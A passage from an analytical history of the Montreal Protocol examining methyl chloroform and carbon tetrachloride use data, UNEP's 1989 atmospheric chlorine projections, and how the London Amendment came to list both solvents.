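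The same table suggests that the faster growth in production in 1988 and 1989 happened outside the United States, where there is less evidence on how customers used the solvent. American production grew by 47,000 tonnes in the two years before 1987 and by 41,000 in the two years after. Subtracting American production from the three-region totals leaves 320,000 tonnes for Western Europe and Japan in 1985, 312,000 in 1987 and 361,000 in 1989. But American demand did accelerate, because fewer of the extra tonnes went abroad, and in 1989 it was about 21,000 tonnes above its own trend.

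### The apparent fall in American cleaning use

A later estimate seems to contradict this growth. EPA's *U.S. Solvent Cleaning Industry and the Transition to Non Ozone Depleting Substances* (2004), which the consultancy ICF prepared, estimates that American solvent cleaning used 407 million pounds (185,000 tonnes) of methyl chloroform in 1986 and 251 million pounds (114,000 tonnes) in 1990, a drop of 38%. Taken at face value, these figures would rule out a large shift to the unlisted solvent.

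| Year | Methyl chloroform (million pounds) | CFC-113 (million pounds) | Basis of the methyl chloroform figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 407 | 134 | Demand reported by a trade journal |
| 1987 | 359 | 127 | Straight line from 1986 to 1989 |
| 1988 | 311 | 119 | Straight line from 1986 to 1989 |
| 1989 | 262 | 112 | EPA's system for tracking ozone-depleting chemicals |
| 1990 | 251 | 94 | Straight line from 1989 to 1992 |
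| 1991 | 239 | 84 | Straight line from 1989 to 1992 |
| 1992 | 228 | 47 | EPA's tracking system |

Most of the fall occurs where ICF switched data sources. For 1986, ICF took total demand from the *Chemical Marketing Reporter* and assigned 69% of it to cleaning. For 1989, it started from production, imports and exports in EPA's tracking system, which does not count feedstock, and then applied an adjusted version of the journal's breakdown of uses. It had no separate observations for 1987, 1988 or 1990.

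The journal's demand figures and the tracking system's consumption figures differed even for the same year. When ICF estimated how much solvent companies had stockpiled, it subtracted the average gap between the two. It did not make this correction when it joined the two sources to make the series on cleaning use.

The 1989 figure seems too low when checked against total demand. Trade estimates put American demand for all purposes at 262,000 tonnes in 1986 and 312,000 in 1989. If cleaning use had dropped from 185,000 tonnes to 119,000, all other uses combined would have had to grow from 77,000 tonnes to 193,000 in three years. Cleaning use may have fallen modestly, since companies were recycling more solvent and fitting their degreasing machines with better controls, but a fall of more than a third by 1989 is hard to believe.

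The 2004 estimates also cannot show whether customers within an industry moved from one solvent to the other. ICF assigned 60% of each year's methyl chloroform to metal cleaning, 31% to precision cleaning and 9% to electronics cleaning, and it used fixed proportions for CFC-113 as well. These percentages would have stayed the same even if half of all electronics firms had changed solvents in 1989.

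### Different customers

The starting proportions still show how little the two markets overlapped. In 1986 American firms that cleaned metal used about 244 million pounds of methyl chloroform and only 14.5 million of CFC-113. Electronics firms used 95 million pounds of CFC-113 and 35 million of methyl chloroform. Circuit board manufacturers needed a solvent that removed soldering residue without harming components. Methyl chloroform was the cheap choice for stripping grease from metal.

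Dow tried to enter the electronics market with Prelete, a cleaner based on methyl chloroform. Kenneth Dishart, a consultant who reviewed the 2004 EPA report, recalled that Prelete "was never able to make much headway". A blend of CFC-113 and methanol dominated electronics cleaning instead. His recollection is one expert's view and covers only the United States, but it counts against a large switch of the kind critics of the treaty feared.

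Much of the growth in methyl chloroform use seems to have come from outside cleaning. The trade journal attributed 69% of American demand to cleaning in 1986. In its January 1992 figures, metal cleaning and electronics together made up 52%, aerosols 12%, adhesives and feedstock 10% each, coatings and inks 7%, and textiles and miscellaneous uses the rest. If cleaning's share fell steadily between those dates, cleaners used roughly 180,000 tonnes in 1986 and 190,000 in 1989, and other uses would account for about four-fifths of the growth in American demand. This is only a rough estimate, since the share may not have fallen steadily.

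Companies had reasons to choose methyl chloroform that were unrelated to the Montreal Protocol. The 2004 report notes that many users had turned to methyl chloroform and CFC-113 to avoid the solvent trichloroethylene, partly because it was a suspected carcinogen. Smog rules had also been moving users towards methyl chloroform since the 1960s, and could have kept doing so after 1987, in paints, glues and spray cans as well as in cleaning.

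Feedstock demand explains little of the excess. Chemical companies used methyl chloroform to make HCFC-142b, whose reported production rose by about 3,400 tonnes between 1987 and 1989. Making the extra HCFC-142b requires about 4,500 tonnes of methyl chloroform if none is wasted.

The companies that EPA named in 1994 as changing their practices were moving away from methyl chloroform. The battery maker Eveready used 90% less of it at a North Carolina plant in 1990 than in 1988, and Boeing planned a 20% company-wide cut by 1992. The list was bound to favour companies that were cutting their use, because a company that adopted methyl chloroform had no environmental achievement to announce.

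### What the air measurements add

Solvents evaporate soon after use, so a surge in consumption should appear in the atmosphere within a year or so. In *Source Gases*, a chapter of the 1991 international assessment, Fraser, Harriss and colleagues report that methyl chloroform was increasing by 4.0% a year in 1987 and 3.7% in 1989. Over the same period, the growth rate of CFC-113 rose from 7% to about 9%. At first sight, growth was slowing in the unlisted solvent and speeding up in the listed one.

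The methyl chloroform comparison is misleading. The 1989 figure is the average yearly rise over a twelve-year record, 5.5 parts per trillion (ppt), divided by the 1989 concentration, so it cannot show whether the rise changed after 1987. Because the concentration kept growing, even an unchanged yearly rise would be a smaller percentage each year.

Air samples from Hokkaido in Japan are more useful, because Makide's team at the University of Tokyo calculated a separate rate for recent years. Methyl chloroform rose there by 4 ppt a year from 1980 to 1990, but by 5 ppt a year from 1987 to 1990. CFC-113 rose by 5.5 ppt a year over the longer record and by 7.9 ppt a year over the same recent years. Both gases were increasing faster than before, which agrees with the production and sales figures.

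The atmosphere also confirms the turning point. Kurylo and colleagues report that concentrations of methyl chloroform rose until 1991 and fell afterwards.

Air measurements are less helpful for checking the exact tonnages. *The history of methyl chloroform emissions* (McCulloch and Midgley, 2001) assembled the standard production record and found significant discrepancies between the concentrations it implied and measured concentrations, particularly in later years. *A quantitative assessment of uncertainties affecting estimates of global mean OH* (Wang, McElroy and colleagues, 2008) used an atmospheric model to estimate emissions from air measurements. Its result for 1988 to 1994 was about 10% below the industry-based estimates. Ten percent of 1989 production is more than 70,000 tonnes, which exceeds the whole supposed excess. However, only an error that changed around 1987 could create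 or hide a shift, because a steady error of that size would leave the growth pattern intact.

### Carbon tetrachloride

American cleaners did not move to carbon tetrachloride. The 2004 EPA report estimates that they used about 430 tonnes in 1986 and roughly 5 tonnes in 1989. The 1986 figure is little more than a guess, because ICF assumed that solvent use made up 5% of a trade category that was mostly feedstock. But even several times that amount would have been tiny compared with the 61,000 tonnes of CFC-113 that the same industry used.

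British figures for carbon tetrachloride do not separate solvent use from use as a raw material. A minister put British consumption in 1989 at 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 33,000 tonnes of CFCs (Hansard, 1991). That much carbon tetrachloride would make about 31,000 to 45,000 tonnes of CFC-11 or CFC-12, so CFC production could account for all of it.

The greater risk lay in the Eastern European and developing-country factories that still cleaned with carbon tetrachloride, for which no comparable sales figures exist. Judging by the AFEAS production figures, manufacturers of CFC-11 and CFC-12 needed about 410,000 tonnes less carbon tetrachloride in 1990 than in 1987, which left a large spare supply. Carbon tetrachloride does eleven times as much damage to ozone per kilogram as methyl chloroform, so if solvent users had taken just over 1% of those 410,000 tonnes, they would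 have done as much harm as the entire 48,000-tonne excess of methyl chloroform.

A shift of this size could easily go unnoticed in the atmospheric record. Fraser and colleagues report that carbon tetrachloride rose by about 1.6 ppt (± 0.3) a year, but this too is an average over more than a decade. The margin of error alone corresponds to roughly 8,000 tonnes of gas a year. A drop in leaks from CFC factories could also have hidden an increase in solvent use.

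### How much switching the figures allow

The shortfall in CFC-113 sales against their earlier trend puts a rough upper limit on how much CFC-113 use had switched to methyl chloroform by 1989. That limit is 21,000 to 43,000 tonnes, depending on the base period, or 9 to 19% of CFC-113 sales in 1987. The true figure was probably well below this, because some CFC-113 users recycled solvent instead of buying a substitute, and the two chemicals had largely different customers.

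Even at the ceiling, the switch would have benefited the ozone layer by about 30,000 ODP tonnes. The stronger reason to control methyl chloroform was that production already exceeded 700,000 tonnes a year and was still growing, whatever the cause.

A better estimate would need sales by industry in Western Europe and Japan, where production accelerated, and reliable figures from before the treaty, which governments did not collect for chemicals they had not listed. Most of the existing data came from manufacturers. Companies began voluntarily reporting annual production and sales in the late 1980s to help scientists estimate emissions (Midgley, McCulloch and Simmonds, 1999, *The Phase-Out Of Methyl Chloroform And The Decline In Tropospheric Chlorine*). Other estimates could differ widely. The US International Trade Commission put American production in 1985 at 395,000 tonnes, nearly 50% more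 than the 268,000 tonnes that EPA later judged realistic.

The official treaty data start too late to show whether use moved to the unlisted solvents. Countries had to report base-year data for 1986 on the original eight chemicals, but for 1989 on those that governments added in London, including both solvents (UNEP 2001). The first official figures for methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride therefore cover a year when any early switching would already have happened. As late as October 1992, the British government could estimate world production of CFCs in 1991, at 681,000 tonnes, but had no worldwide figure for methyl chloroform (Hansard 1992).

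## How much ozone protection would the unlisted chemicals have cancelled?

Leaving methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride outside the treaty would have cancelled between a third and a little over half of the reduction in chlorine that governments could otherwise have achieved by 2050. This estimate is based on projections that UNEP gave governments in 1989. The size of the loss depends mainly on how fast methyl chloroform use is assumed to grow. It doesn't depend on whether anyone switched to these solvents from CFC-113, because they already had large markets.

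### How much chlorine a steady emission adds

The atmosphere destroys a roughly constant fraction of a long-lived gas each year, equal to one divided by the gas's lifetime. If M is the amount in the air, E is yearly emissions and τ is the lifetime in years, then

yearly change in M = E − M/τ

As the gas builds up, the yearly loss grows too, until it equals emissions. The amount in the air then stays constant at

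M = E × τ

UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), the record of a Nairobi meeting that includes a draft scientific synthesis, gives methyl chloroform emissions of 570,000 tonnes a year and an atmospheric lifetime of 6.3 years. If emissions stayed at that rate, the amount in the atmosphere would level off at the product of the two, about 3.59 million tonnes. One part per trillion (ppt) of methyl chloroform throughout the atmosphere weighs about 23,600 tonnes, so this comes to 152 ppt. Each molecule carries three chlorine atoms, which makes 456 ppt of chlorine, or 0.46 parts per billion by volume (ppbv). The air of the late 1980s held about 3 ppbv of chlorine in total, including 0.6 ppbv from methyl chloride, which occurs naturally.

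UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), the November revision of the draft, puts CFC-11 emissions at 360,000 tonnes a year and the gas's lifetime at 60 years. By the same calculation, CFC-11 emitted at that rate would eventually supply about 2.7 ppbv of chlorine, nearly six times as much as methyl chloroform, even though less of it was emitted.

A gas that starts from zero reaches 90% of its eventual level after about 2.3 lifetimes, which is 15 years for methyl chloroform and nearly 140 for CFC-11. The table applies the formula to the November figures. In UNEP's model, each gas mixes through only 95% of the atmosphere, which would raise the eventual levels by about 5%.

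| Gas | Lifetime (years) | 1985 emissions (thousand tonnes) | Chlorine in the air, 1985 (ppbv) | Eventual chlorine at 1985 emissions (ppbv) | Share already reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl chloroform | 6 | 600 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 68% |
| HCFC-22 | 15 | 140 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 58% |
| CFC-11 | 60 | 360 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 25% |
| CFC-12 | 120 | 450 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 15% |
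| CFC-113 | 90 | 165 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7% |

By 1985 methyl chloroform was already doing most of the harm it would ever do at that level of use, while three-quarters of the chlorine from CFC-11 was still to come. A tonne of either gas adds almost the same amount of chlorine to the air on release, since the molecules have similar weights and three chlorine atoms each, but after 20 years about 4% of the methyl chloroform would remain, compared with 72% of the CFC-11.

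### Methyl chloroform's share of the damage in the 1980s

UNEP attributed 13% of the chlorine in the air in 1985 to methyl chloroform, 13% to carbon tetrachloride, and 22% and 25% to the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Both 1989 reports nevertheless estimated that methyl chloroform contributed about as much to ozone loss at the time as carbon tetrachloride or either of those CFCs.

That statement looks generous on the raw shares but holds up better after allowing for how readily each gas releases its chlorine. Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 international assessment, estimated how much of each gas's chlorine is free to attack ozone in the lower stratosphere. Methyl chloroform releases nearly all of its chlorine and CFC-12 only about half. Applying their weights to the 1985 concentrations gives methyl chloroform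 16% of the free chlorine, carbon tetrachloride 15%, CFC-12 17% and CFC-11 24%. So methyl chloroform did roughly as much damage as CFC-12 or carbon tetrachloride, and about two-thirds as much as CFC-11.

Methyl chloroform would have looked much less important under the treaty's method, which weights each chemical by its ozone depletion potential (ODP). On that basis, it made up only about 5% of 1985 emissions of these gases. ODP understates the near-term harm from short-lived gases such as methyl chloroform.

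### Five projections for 2050

Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who had addressed the Leesburg workshop in 1986, presented the draft synthesis to governments in Nairobi in the late summer of 1989. UNEP projected chlorine under five sets of controls, and assumed in all of them that

- every country took part;
- demand for the goods and services that used CFCs grew by 3% a year until 2050;
- uncontrolled emissions of methyl chloroform and HCFC-22 also grew by 3% a year until 2050;
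- uncontrolled emissions of carbon tetrachloride did not grow.

In the four projections with a CFC phase-out, CFC use ended in 2000 and HCFCs took over part of the market.

| Controls | Chlorine in 2050 (ppbv) | Predicted extra ozone loss at high latitudes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 1987 treaty | About 8 | 4–12% |
| CFC phase-out, no limit on methyl chloroform | About 6 | 4–6% |
| CFC phase-out, methyl chloroform frozen at its 1986 level | About 4.5 | Up to 4% |
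| Phase-out of CFCs and both solvents | About 3.5 | Up to 3% |
| The same, with much lower HCFC use | Slightly below the 1989 level of 3 | Not modelled |

Ending CFC use, instead of halving it as the 1987 treaty required, lowers chlorine in 2050 by about 2 ppbv. Freezing methyl chloroform use lowers it by another 1.5 ppbv. Ending the use of both methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride lowers it by a further 1 ppbv, and the steady-state formula suggests that methyl chloroform accounts for slightly more than half of that. Together, the measures on the two solvents lower chlorine by about 2.5 ppbv, which is more than the reduction from ending CFC use instead of halving it.

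Fully phasing out CFCs and solvents therefore lowers chlorine by 4.5 ppbv compared with the 1987 treaty, while phasing out CFCs alone lowers it by 2 ppbv. Leaving out the solvents loses 56% of the possible reduction (2.5 of 4.5 ppbv).

UNEP's last projection changes only the HCFCs. In the others, HCFCs with an average ODP of 0.05 take half of the market that CFCs would have had without regulation. At 3% growth, that market would be more than six times its 1986 size by 2050, so the HCFC tonnage would be over three times the CFC tonnage of 1986, enough to add up even at a low ODP. The last projection cuts the HCFC share to 20% and the average ODP to 0.02, which lowers chlorine by a little more than 0.5 ppbv.

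In none of the five projections would the Antarctic ozone hole have closed by 2050. UNEP put the threshold for closing it at 1.5 to 2 ppbv of chlorine, the level of the 1970s, and only the projection with low HCFC use ever reached it, some time after 2100. Even with no CFCs left in the air, the solvents could have kept chlorine near that threshold indefinitely. At 1985 emissions they would eventually supply about 1.05 ppbv, and natural methyl chloride would add 0.6 ppbv, for a total of 1.65 ppbv.

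Every projection assumed full participation, which made the results look too optimistic. The scientific panel told the Nairobi meeting that if developing countries used as much as the 1987 treaty allowed them, their emissions alone would exceed the world total at the time. Delegates from some of those countries called that case extremely unrealistic.

### How far the result depends on growth

Most of the benefit from controlling methyl chloroform in these projections comes from preventing growth that had not yet happened. When emissions grow at a steady rate g, the amount in the air grows at the same rate, and the formula becomes

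M = E × τ ÷ (1 + g × τ)

where E is the current year's emissions. The table starts from 570,000 tonnes in 1986 and shows how much chlorine methyl chloroform would supply in 2050 at different rates of growth.

| Yearly growth | Emissions in 2050 (million tonnes) | Chlorine in 2050 (ppbv) | Excess over a freeze (ppbv) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
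| 3% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

On this simple calculation, a freeze would prevent 2.1 ppbv if the alternative were 3% growth, compared with the 1.5 ppbv difference between UNEP's rounded totals. UNEP therefore did not exaggerate the effect of 3% growth. It is harder to judge whether to expect such growth, because changing the rate by one percentage point halves or doubles the result.

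Production had grown by about 3% a year or more since 1985, which supported the assumption. But at 3% a year for 64 years, production of this one solvent would reach 3.8 million tonnes in 2050, almost four times the entire 1985 output of CFCs. American production had fallen in the early 1980s, so growth was not automatic. UNEP's technical experts found that substitutes already existed for all three main uses (cleaning, adhesives and aerosols) and that users could cut consumption by 90 to 95%. With those substitutes available, production might well have stopped growing even without a treaty.

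By UNEP's figures, if methyl chloroform use had stayed flat, chlorine in 2050 would have been about 1.5 ppbv lower in the first two projections. The 1987 treaty would then have led to about 6.5 ppbv, a CFC phase-out to 4.5, and a phase-out of CFCs and both solvents to 3.5. Even on this more cautious estimate, leaving out the solvents would have lost 1 ppbv, a third of the 3 ppbv reduction possible beyond the 1987 treaty.

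For carbon tetrachloride, UNEP worried that assuming no growth might be too optimistic, because its concentration was rising by about 1% a year. But constant emissions would produce the same rise while the gas was still climbing towards its steady level, so the rise is not evidence that emissions were growing. With a 50-year lifetime and constant emissions of 80,000 tonnes a year, the formula gives an increase of about 1 ppt a year on a concentration of 100 ppt, or 1%.

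### Two model substitutes, X and Y

The five projections compare the air in a single year. Governments also needed to know how high chlorine would peak and how soon it would fall below 2 ppbv, the upper end of the range in which the Antarctic hole had appeared. The November report includes a study of these questions, *Transient Scenarios for Atmospheric Chlorine and Bromine*. *Present State of Knowledge of the Upper Atmosphere 1990* (Watson, Kurylo and colleagues, 1990) credits the study to Michael Prather and Robert Watson.

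In Prather and Watson's reference case, emissions of CFCs, both solvents and HCFC-22 grow until 1990, stay constant for ten years and stop at the end of 2000. Chlorine peaks at 4.78 ppbv and falls below 2 ppbv in 2073. Stopping five years later raises the peak by 0.5 ppbv and delays the return to 2 ppbv by 18 years. These dates are approximate because they depend on the gases' assumed lifetimes. Chlorine would return to 2 ppbv in 2053 if all the lifetimes were 25% shorter, and in about 2095 if they were 25% longer.

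They then tested what would happen if new chlorinated chemicals replaced the old ones. They used two hypothetical chemicals, each with one chlorine atom and a molecular weight of 115.

- **X** lasts 15 years, like HCFC-22.
- **Y** lasts 6 years, like methyl chloroform.

In the long run, a kilogram of X contributes 0.10 times as much chlorine as a kilogram of CFC-11, based on their lifetimes, molecular weights and numbers of chlorine atoms: (15 ÷ 60) × (137.4 ÷ 115) × (1 ÷ 3). For Y the ratio is 0.04. The table shows the effect if the substitutes replace a quarter or all of the old chemicals by weight from 2001 to 2030 and then go out of use. In the last row, methyl chloroform itself instead stays in use at its 1990 level until 2030.

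| Case | Chlorine in 2030 (ppbv) | In 2050 | In 2075 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No substitutes | 2.99 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| X replaces 25% | 3.30 | 2.54 | 2.00 |
| X replaces 100% | 4.23 | 2.79 | 2.04 |
| Y replaces 25% | 3.14 | 2.47 | 1.98 |
| Y replaces 100% | 3.56 | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| Methyl chloroform continues to 2030 | 3.47 | 2.48 | 1.98 |

Temporary use of a short-lived chemical raises chlorine while the use lasts but hardly changes the date of recovery. Even full replacement by X changes chlorine in 2075 by only 0.06 ppbv. Most of the chlorine left in the air by then comes from CFCs and carbon tetrachloride released before 2001. None of these cases raised the peak, because chlorine from the old chemicals fell at least as fast as the substitutes added it.

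Methyl chloroform behaves like Y but has three chlorine atoms to Y's one, so continuing to release 600,000 tonnes of it is equivalent to releasing 1.8 million tonnes of Y. Its continued use adds nearly 0.5 ppbv in 2030, but most of that excess disappears within a decade of the phase-out. Carbon tetrachloride has a 50-year lifetime, so it would not clear that quickly, and Prather and Watson grouped it with the CFCs as a chemical to eliminate as soon as possible.

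These reassuring results hold only if the substitutes are phased out on schedule and do not grow too much in the meantime. If X replaced half of the old chemicals and stayed in use throughout the century, chlorine would be 2.35 ppbv in 2100, compared with 1.64 without X. The study's September draft included a case in which X replaced all of the old chemicals and then grew by 3% a year. In that case, chlorine rose to about 5 ppbv by 2030 instead of falling.

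Incomplete phase-outs were worse than temporary substitutes. If emissions of the whole group fell by only 90%, chlorine would not drop below 2 ppbv until about 2175, and if they fell by only 80%, it never would. Permanently leaving a chemical off the treaty's list has the same kind of effect, because its emissions can continue even if every country complies fully.

The two versions of the study differ on how much methyl chloroform would contribute to a higher peak. In the September version, it accounts for half of the extra 0.5 ppbv from a five-year delay, whereas in the November version CFCs account for 87% of the increase. The later figure fits the formula better, because methyl chloroform is close to its steady level after ten years of constant emissions, and five more years add very little. Cutting methyl chloroform emissions could still lower the peak, but only if governments acted before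 CFC emissions stopped.

In *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine* (*Nature*, 1990), Prather and Watson concluded that chlorine and bromine could return to pre-ozone-hole levels by the end of the twenty-first century, but only under stricter limits than governments were then proposing.

### Which conclusions lasted

After governments agreed in London to phase out CFCs and both solvents, a team led by Prather revised the calculations for the 1991 assessment. The team now expected chlorine to peak at about 4.1 ppbv in the late 1990s, almost 1 ppbv lower than previously expected, mainly because cuts would begin well before 2000. It also shortened the estimated lifetime of CFC-11 from 60 years to 55.

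The main test was to change the timetable for one group of chemicals at a time. In the base case, chlorine falls below 2 ppbv in 2061. The last column adds up, year by year, how far chlorine exceeds its 1985 level, a rough measure of people's total exposure to extra ultraviolet light.

| Change to the timetable | Peak (ppbv) | Return to 2 ppbv | Total excess over the 1985 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
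| CFCs and carbon tetrachloride three years sooner | −0.18 | 7 years earlier | −33% |
| Methyl chloroform three years sooner | −0.03 | No change | −6% |
| Methyl chloroform on the faster CFC timetable | −0.10 | No change | −13% |
| A 20-year HCFC replaces 20% of CFCs, grows, and ends by 2030 | +0.01 | 2 years later | +18% |
| A 2-year HCFC does the same | +0.01 | No change | +3% |

Long-lived and short-lived gases still had different effects after the revision. The timing of CFC and carbon tetrachloride cuts largely determines the date of recovery, while methyl chloroform affects the peak and the years around it. Temporary HCFCs still barely affected the peak, but the new measure made their harm easier to see. An HCFC with a 20-year lifetime added almost a fifth to the total excess, even though it delayed recovery by only two years.

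The 1989 predictions of ozone loss were less accurate than the predictions of chlorine. The models behind them included only reactions between gases. By 1991 most models also included reactions on sulphate particles, which make chlorine more destructive in the lower stratosphere. For winter at 60 degrees north, the older chemistry gave an ozone loss of 1 to 2% over the 1980s and the newer chemistry gave 3 to 4%. Satellites had measured 6 to 8%. The percentages governments saw in 1989 were therefore probably too low for a given amount of chlorine, which strengthens the case for having listed the solvents.

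Atmospheric measurements later tested the claim about methyl chloroform directly. According to NOAA (2000), its emissions fell very rapidly between 1996 and 1999, after treaty limits and voluntary cuts had sharply reduced production. NOAA monitoring in 1998 and 1999 found that its concentration had dropped to less than half its 1992 peak. This decline was the main reason the combined ozone-depleting strength of chlorine and bromine in the air was falling by about 1% a year.

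Total chlorine has also followed the projections fairly closely. Prather and colleagues' scenario of near-global compliance projected 3.76 ppbv for 2005 and 3.45 for 2010, and NOAA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODSs) and Related Chemicals* gives about 3.4 ppbv for 2008. The decline slowed from 21 ppt a year in 2003–2004 to 14 in 2007–2008. Some slowing was to be expected as methyl chloroform disappeared, because the remaining CFCs and carbon tetrachloride take decades to break down.

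## How did the London and Copenhagen amendments widen the list?

In London in June 1990, governments set phase-out dates for methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and ten more CFCs, and required countries to report HCFCs without limiting them. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the phase-out of both solvents forward to 1996, put a falling cap on HCFCs and banned a group of bromine compounds that had hardly reached the market. Delegations argued more about how quickly methyl chloroform could be phased out and whether HCFCs needed an end date than about whether to list the solvents.

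### What Tolba proposed

The bargaining began in Nairobi on 28 August 1989, at the meeting where Watson presented the five projections. Delegations from 29 parties to the treaty attended, along with 18 countries that had not joined. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, opened with proposals that went well beyond the 1987 treaty. According to the meeting report from UNEP, he wanted governments to

- end production of the five listed CFCs by 2000 and their consumption by 2005;
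- control any other CFC with an ODP above 0.1;
- halve halon use by 1995 and set a date for ending it;
- list methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, with a schedule for phasing them out;
- report their production and trade in HCFCs and HFCs every year.

Tolba also called for careful limits on substitutes, but the only duty he proposed for HCFCs was reporting.

UNEP's technical panel had made it easier to argue for listing the solvents. It judged that countries could end all uses of carbon tetrachloride except as feedstock by 2000, because many had already done so. In the United States, Europe and Japan, these uses took only 3 to 9% of production, so the governments with the largest chemical industries had little to lose by listing it.

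Developing countries were more wary. One delegation said governments could lengthen the list only if all countries had equal access to affordable alternatives. Others objected that substitutes cost far more than CFCs, and that the extra expense would be hardest on countries that had done little to cause the problem.

### A threshold, a class or a list of names

Victor Buxton, the Canadian chairman, explained that Tolba's ODP threshold was meant to close loopholes. Harmful CFCs existed outside the 1987 list, and companies could develop more. Delegations agreed with this aim but disagreed about how to achieve it.

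A threshold can cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but it makes a chemical's legal status depend on a calculation that scientists keep revising. The ODP estimates in front of the delegates ran from 0.10 to 0.16 for methyl chloroform and from 0.07 to 0.11 for HCFC-141b. If a threshold of 0.1 had applied to every chemical, whether it covered HCFC-141b would have depended on which model governments used. One delegation wanted the treaty to define how to calculate exact ODPs if governments were going to rely on them.

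Several delegations preferred to control all fully halogenated CFCs, the class that American regulators had used in 1978. This approach needed no calculation and would have stopped companies from developing new CFCs. But it would have left out the solvents and HCFCs again, so governments would have had to deal with those separately.

The most ambitious proposal covered every chemical with an ODP above 0.01 and allowed its use only in critical products that the parties had approved. HCFC-22, with an ODP of about 0.05, would have needed approval. The lawyers drafting the text replied that they could not draft this until governments decided which controls would apply to which chemicals, and when. They also could not settle whether the treaty could regulate a class of chemicals without naming each one.

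Governments named every chemical individually, but they named so many that the list works almost like a class. There are 15 possible formulas for CFCs with up to three carbon atoms: three with one carbon, five with two and seven with three. The 1987 treaty listed five of these, and London added the other ten. Counting HCFCs the same way gives 34 formulas, and UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) lists them all. Each listing also covers the chemical's isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. Methyl chloroform is an exception, because a footnote excludes its isomer 1,1,2-trichloroethane.

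This method could not cover a molecule with a longer carbon chain or a different mix of elements. Governments came close to extending it to halons. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, from a working group that met in Geneva in March 1990, contains a draft that listed more than 40 additional halons by name, with a threshold for ozone-depletion potential as the alternative. Governments adopted neither option in London, but promised in a non-binding resolution not to authorise other halons that would threaten the ozone layer.

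### How fast could the solvents go?

Carbon tetrachloride was less contentious than methyl chloroform. Several delegations in Nairobi wanted to end all use except as feedstock by 1995 or 2000, though some asked for more study first. One proposed adding it to the group of CFCs already in Annex A, hoping this would be legally quicker. That would also have let countries offset carbon tetrachloride against CFCs, but governments eventually gave it its own limit.

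Positions on methyl chloroform were much further apart. UNEP's report of the Nairobi meeting gives the range of proposals but seldom names the delegations that made them. A British minister described the European Community's position in an answer to Parliament two days before the London meeting opened (Hansard, 1990).

| Source of the proposal | Timetable for methyl chloroform |
| --- | --- |
| One delegation, Nairobi, 1989 | End in 1992 |
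| Several delegations, Nairobi | End by 1995 or 2000 |
| Several delegations, Nairobi | Cut by 50% before the mid-1990s |
| Several delegations, Nairobi | Freeze in 1991 and agree on cuts in 1994 |
| Some delegations, Nairobi | No cuts until in-depth studies were available |
| European Community, June 1990 | Cut by 25% by 1994 and 50% by 2000, with a review in 1994 |
| Agreed in London, June 1990 | Freeze in 1993, cut by 30% in 1995 and 70% in 2000, end in 2005 |

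As late as March 1990, the negotiators had hardly narrowed these differences. In the Geneva draft, the final reduction for methyl chloroform could come in either 2000 or 2050, and could leave anywhere from zero to 80% of the base-year amount.

Tolba lowered his request before the negotiations ended. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that he asked ministers in London to eliminate carbon tetrachloride by 2000, but only to reduce methyl chloroform considerably by then. Many developed countries also spoke of reductions, while one group of observers thought it feasible to end production by 1992. The final agreement was stricter than the Community's opening position, with a deeper cut by 2000 and a firm end date.

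The choice of base year favoured the solvent makers. The Geneva draft left open whether to measure cuts from 1986, the base year for CFCs, or from 1989. Governments chose 1989. According to industry figures for Western Europe, the United States and Japan, methyl chloroform production was 18% higher in 1989 than in 1986, so the freeze let producers keep all the growth since the treaty.

Solvent makers from the United States, Europe and Japan sent observers to the talks. The observers' recorded contributions in Nairobi and Geneva were mostly offers of data. In Nairobi, one said that producers were already collecting production figures for methyl chloroform and might do the same for carbon tetrachloride. In Geneva, the Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance, a trade group, offered its estimates of how much developing countries consumed. Some delegations did not want to rely on such figures unless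 they came from a disinterested source.

### Should HCFCs have an end date?

In Nairobi, governments disagreed even about reporting, the least they could ask of HCFC producers. One delegation thought a new rule unnecessary because governments had already agreed to report HCFCs under the Vienna Convention. An industry observer offered production data for each compound from the European Community, Japan and the United States. Several delegations welcomed this as a flexible solution, but one objected that reporting was the duty of governments. Another delegation wanted to control HCFCs like any other ozone-depleting chemical.

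One developing country objected for a different reason. It asked to move straight from CFCs to a lasting replacement, even if that meant finishing as late as 2015, so that its industry would not have to pay for two conversions.

By March 1990 the Geneva draft contained two competing plans:

- ban new equipment that used HCFCs from some date between 2020 and 2040, and end production between 2035 and 2060;
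- allow only essential uses from 1993, and end production by 2010 or 2020.

The proposed end dates were up to 50 years apart. Meanwhile, a smaller group wrote a declaration containing a code of conduct for using HCFCs. The group's chairman pointed out that governments could adopt the declaration alongside a binding end date or instead of one. One delegation complained about the haste to regulate HCFCs and other substances "that have not been adequately studied". Others answered that the parties had received the proposals six months in advance, as required.

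In London, Tolba asked the parties to commit to phasing out substitutes within a specified period. Some governments said that deadlines helped industry, because companies then looked for replacements that did not harm ozone. The parties still left the end date for HCFCs out of the treaty.

### What London decided

The London Amendment created two new annexes. Annex B lists the newly controlled substances in three groups.

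| Group in Annex B | Substances | ODP in the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Ten CFCs (CFC-13, 111, 112 and 211 to 217) | 1.0 each |
| II | Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 |
| III | Methyl chloroform | 0.1 |

Each group has its own limit, so a country cannot make room for more carbon tetrachloride by cutting methyl chloroform.

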